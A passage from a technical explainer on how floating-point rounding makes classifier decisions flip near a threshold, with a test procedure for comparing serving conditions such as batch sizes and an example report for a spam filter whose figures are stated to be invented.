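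One proposed remedy is to round every score to a few digits before comparing it with the threshold. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey et al., 2026) recommends this for a tool that audits hiring software. The tool grades several measures of bias, one of which passes if it is at most 0.05. A value that should be exactly 0.05 can come out as 0.050000000000000044, for instance when a computer subtracts 0.95 from 1 in a 64-bit format. Without rounding, the tool marks that value for investigation instead of passing it.

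Rounding to four decimal places fixes this value but moves the fragile point to 0.05005.

| Computed value | At most 0.05? | After rounding to four decimals | At most 0.05 now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050000000000000044 | No | 0.0500 | Yes |
| 0.0500499 | No | 0.0500 | Yes |
| 0.0500501 | No | 0.0501 | No |

The effective threshold is now 0.05005. Two servers that compute 0.0500499 and 0.0500501 for the same case now disagree, though they would have agreed before. Yashwant and colleagues suggest four to six significant digits, not decimal places. With four significant digits, the effective threshold is 0.050005. If scores vary continuously, about as many lie near the new threshold as near the old one, so the number of flips stays about the same.

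Rounding does work when only certain values are possible. The measure in the hiring audit is a share of 500 comparisons, so it can be 0.048, 0.050 or 0.052 but nothing in between. No possible value lies near 0.05005, so rounding safely removes the error. Comparing whole-number counts would be safer still, because 25 cases out of 500 is exactly 5% and the computer never has to store 0.05.

### A test procedure

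A test for flips compares two serving conditions that differ in one respect, such as batches of 1 and batches of 32, with the same number format, hardware, software and padded length. If the batch size and padded length change together, the test cannot show whether rounding or the changed input caused a flip. A company planning to move to new servers should also test the complete change, because its users will experience all the effects at once.

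The operator then runs the first condition several times without changing anything, including after a restart. If the scores differ between these runs, that variation is the baseline for comparing the other conditions. The test should also mix short and long texts. With one attention routine in its normal mode, LMSYS got 4 different outputs when it repeated one prompt at varying batch sizes, but up to 18 when it mixed prompts that shared the beginning of a long text.

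Next, the operator runs the same cases under both conditions and compares the results case by case. The program should save unrounded scores as well as decisions, and count flips separately in each direction. It should also record the margin for each flip, because a flip at a wide margin suggests a cause other than rounding.

Some of those causes are programming errors. Kasa and colleagues deliberately introduced one such error by making classifiers read their result from a fixed place in the padded text instead of the last real token. Moving the padding from one end to the other then changed up to 64 of 64 labels, and more precise arithmetic would not have prevented this.

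A remedy should also be tested for side effects, because it can remove flips by making the classifier less useful. When Kasa and colleagues renumbered the tokens in 15 existing models without retraining them, changing the padded length altered only one label in 29,463, but five of the models then assigned every text to the same class. They therefore also check that predictions remain accurate and varied, and that the test still detects flips in a classifier known to have them.

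The following table shows what a report for the spam filter might contain. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Conditions | bf16, batches of 1 and 32, same GPU, software and padded length |
| Repeated runs of each condition | All scores identical |
| Different messages tested | 20,000 |
| Threshold and density of scores there | 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Average difference in score near the threshold | 0.0016 |
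| Largest difference in score | 0.009 |
| Expected flips | 16 |
| Flips from "deliver" to "remove" | 10 |
| Flips from "remove" to "deliver" | 7 |
| Largest margin among flipped messages | 0.004 |

Rounding is a plausible explanation for the 17 observed flips, because the count is close to the 16 expected and all of them had margins smaller than the largest difference in score. If the operator plans to recompute borderline cases, w should be somewhat larger than 0.009, because a test of 20,000 messages may have missed the largest differences. The test should be repeated after any change of driver, processor or kernel package, since each can change these numbers.
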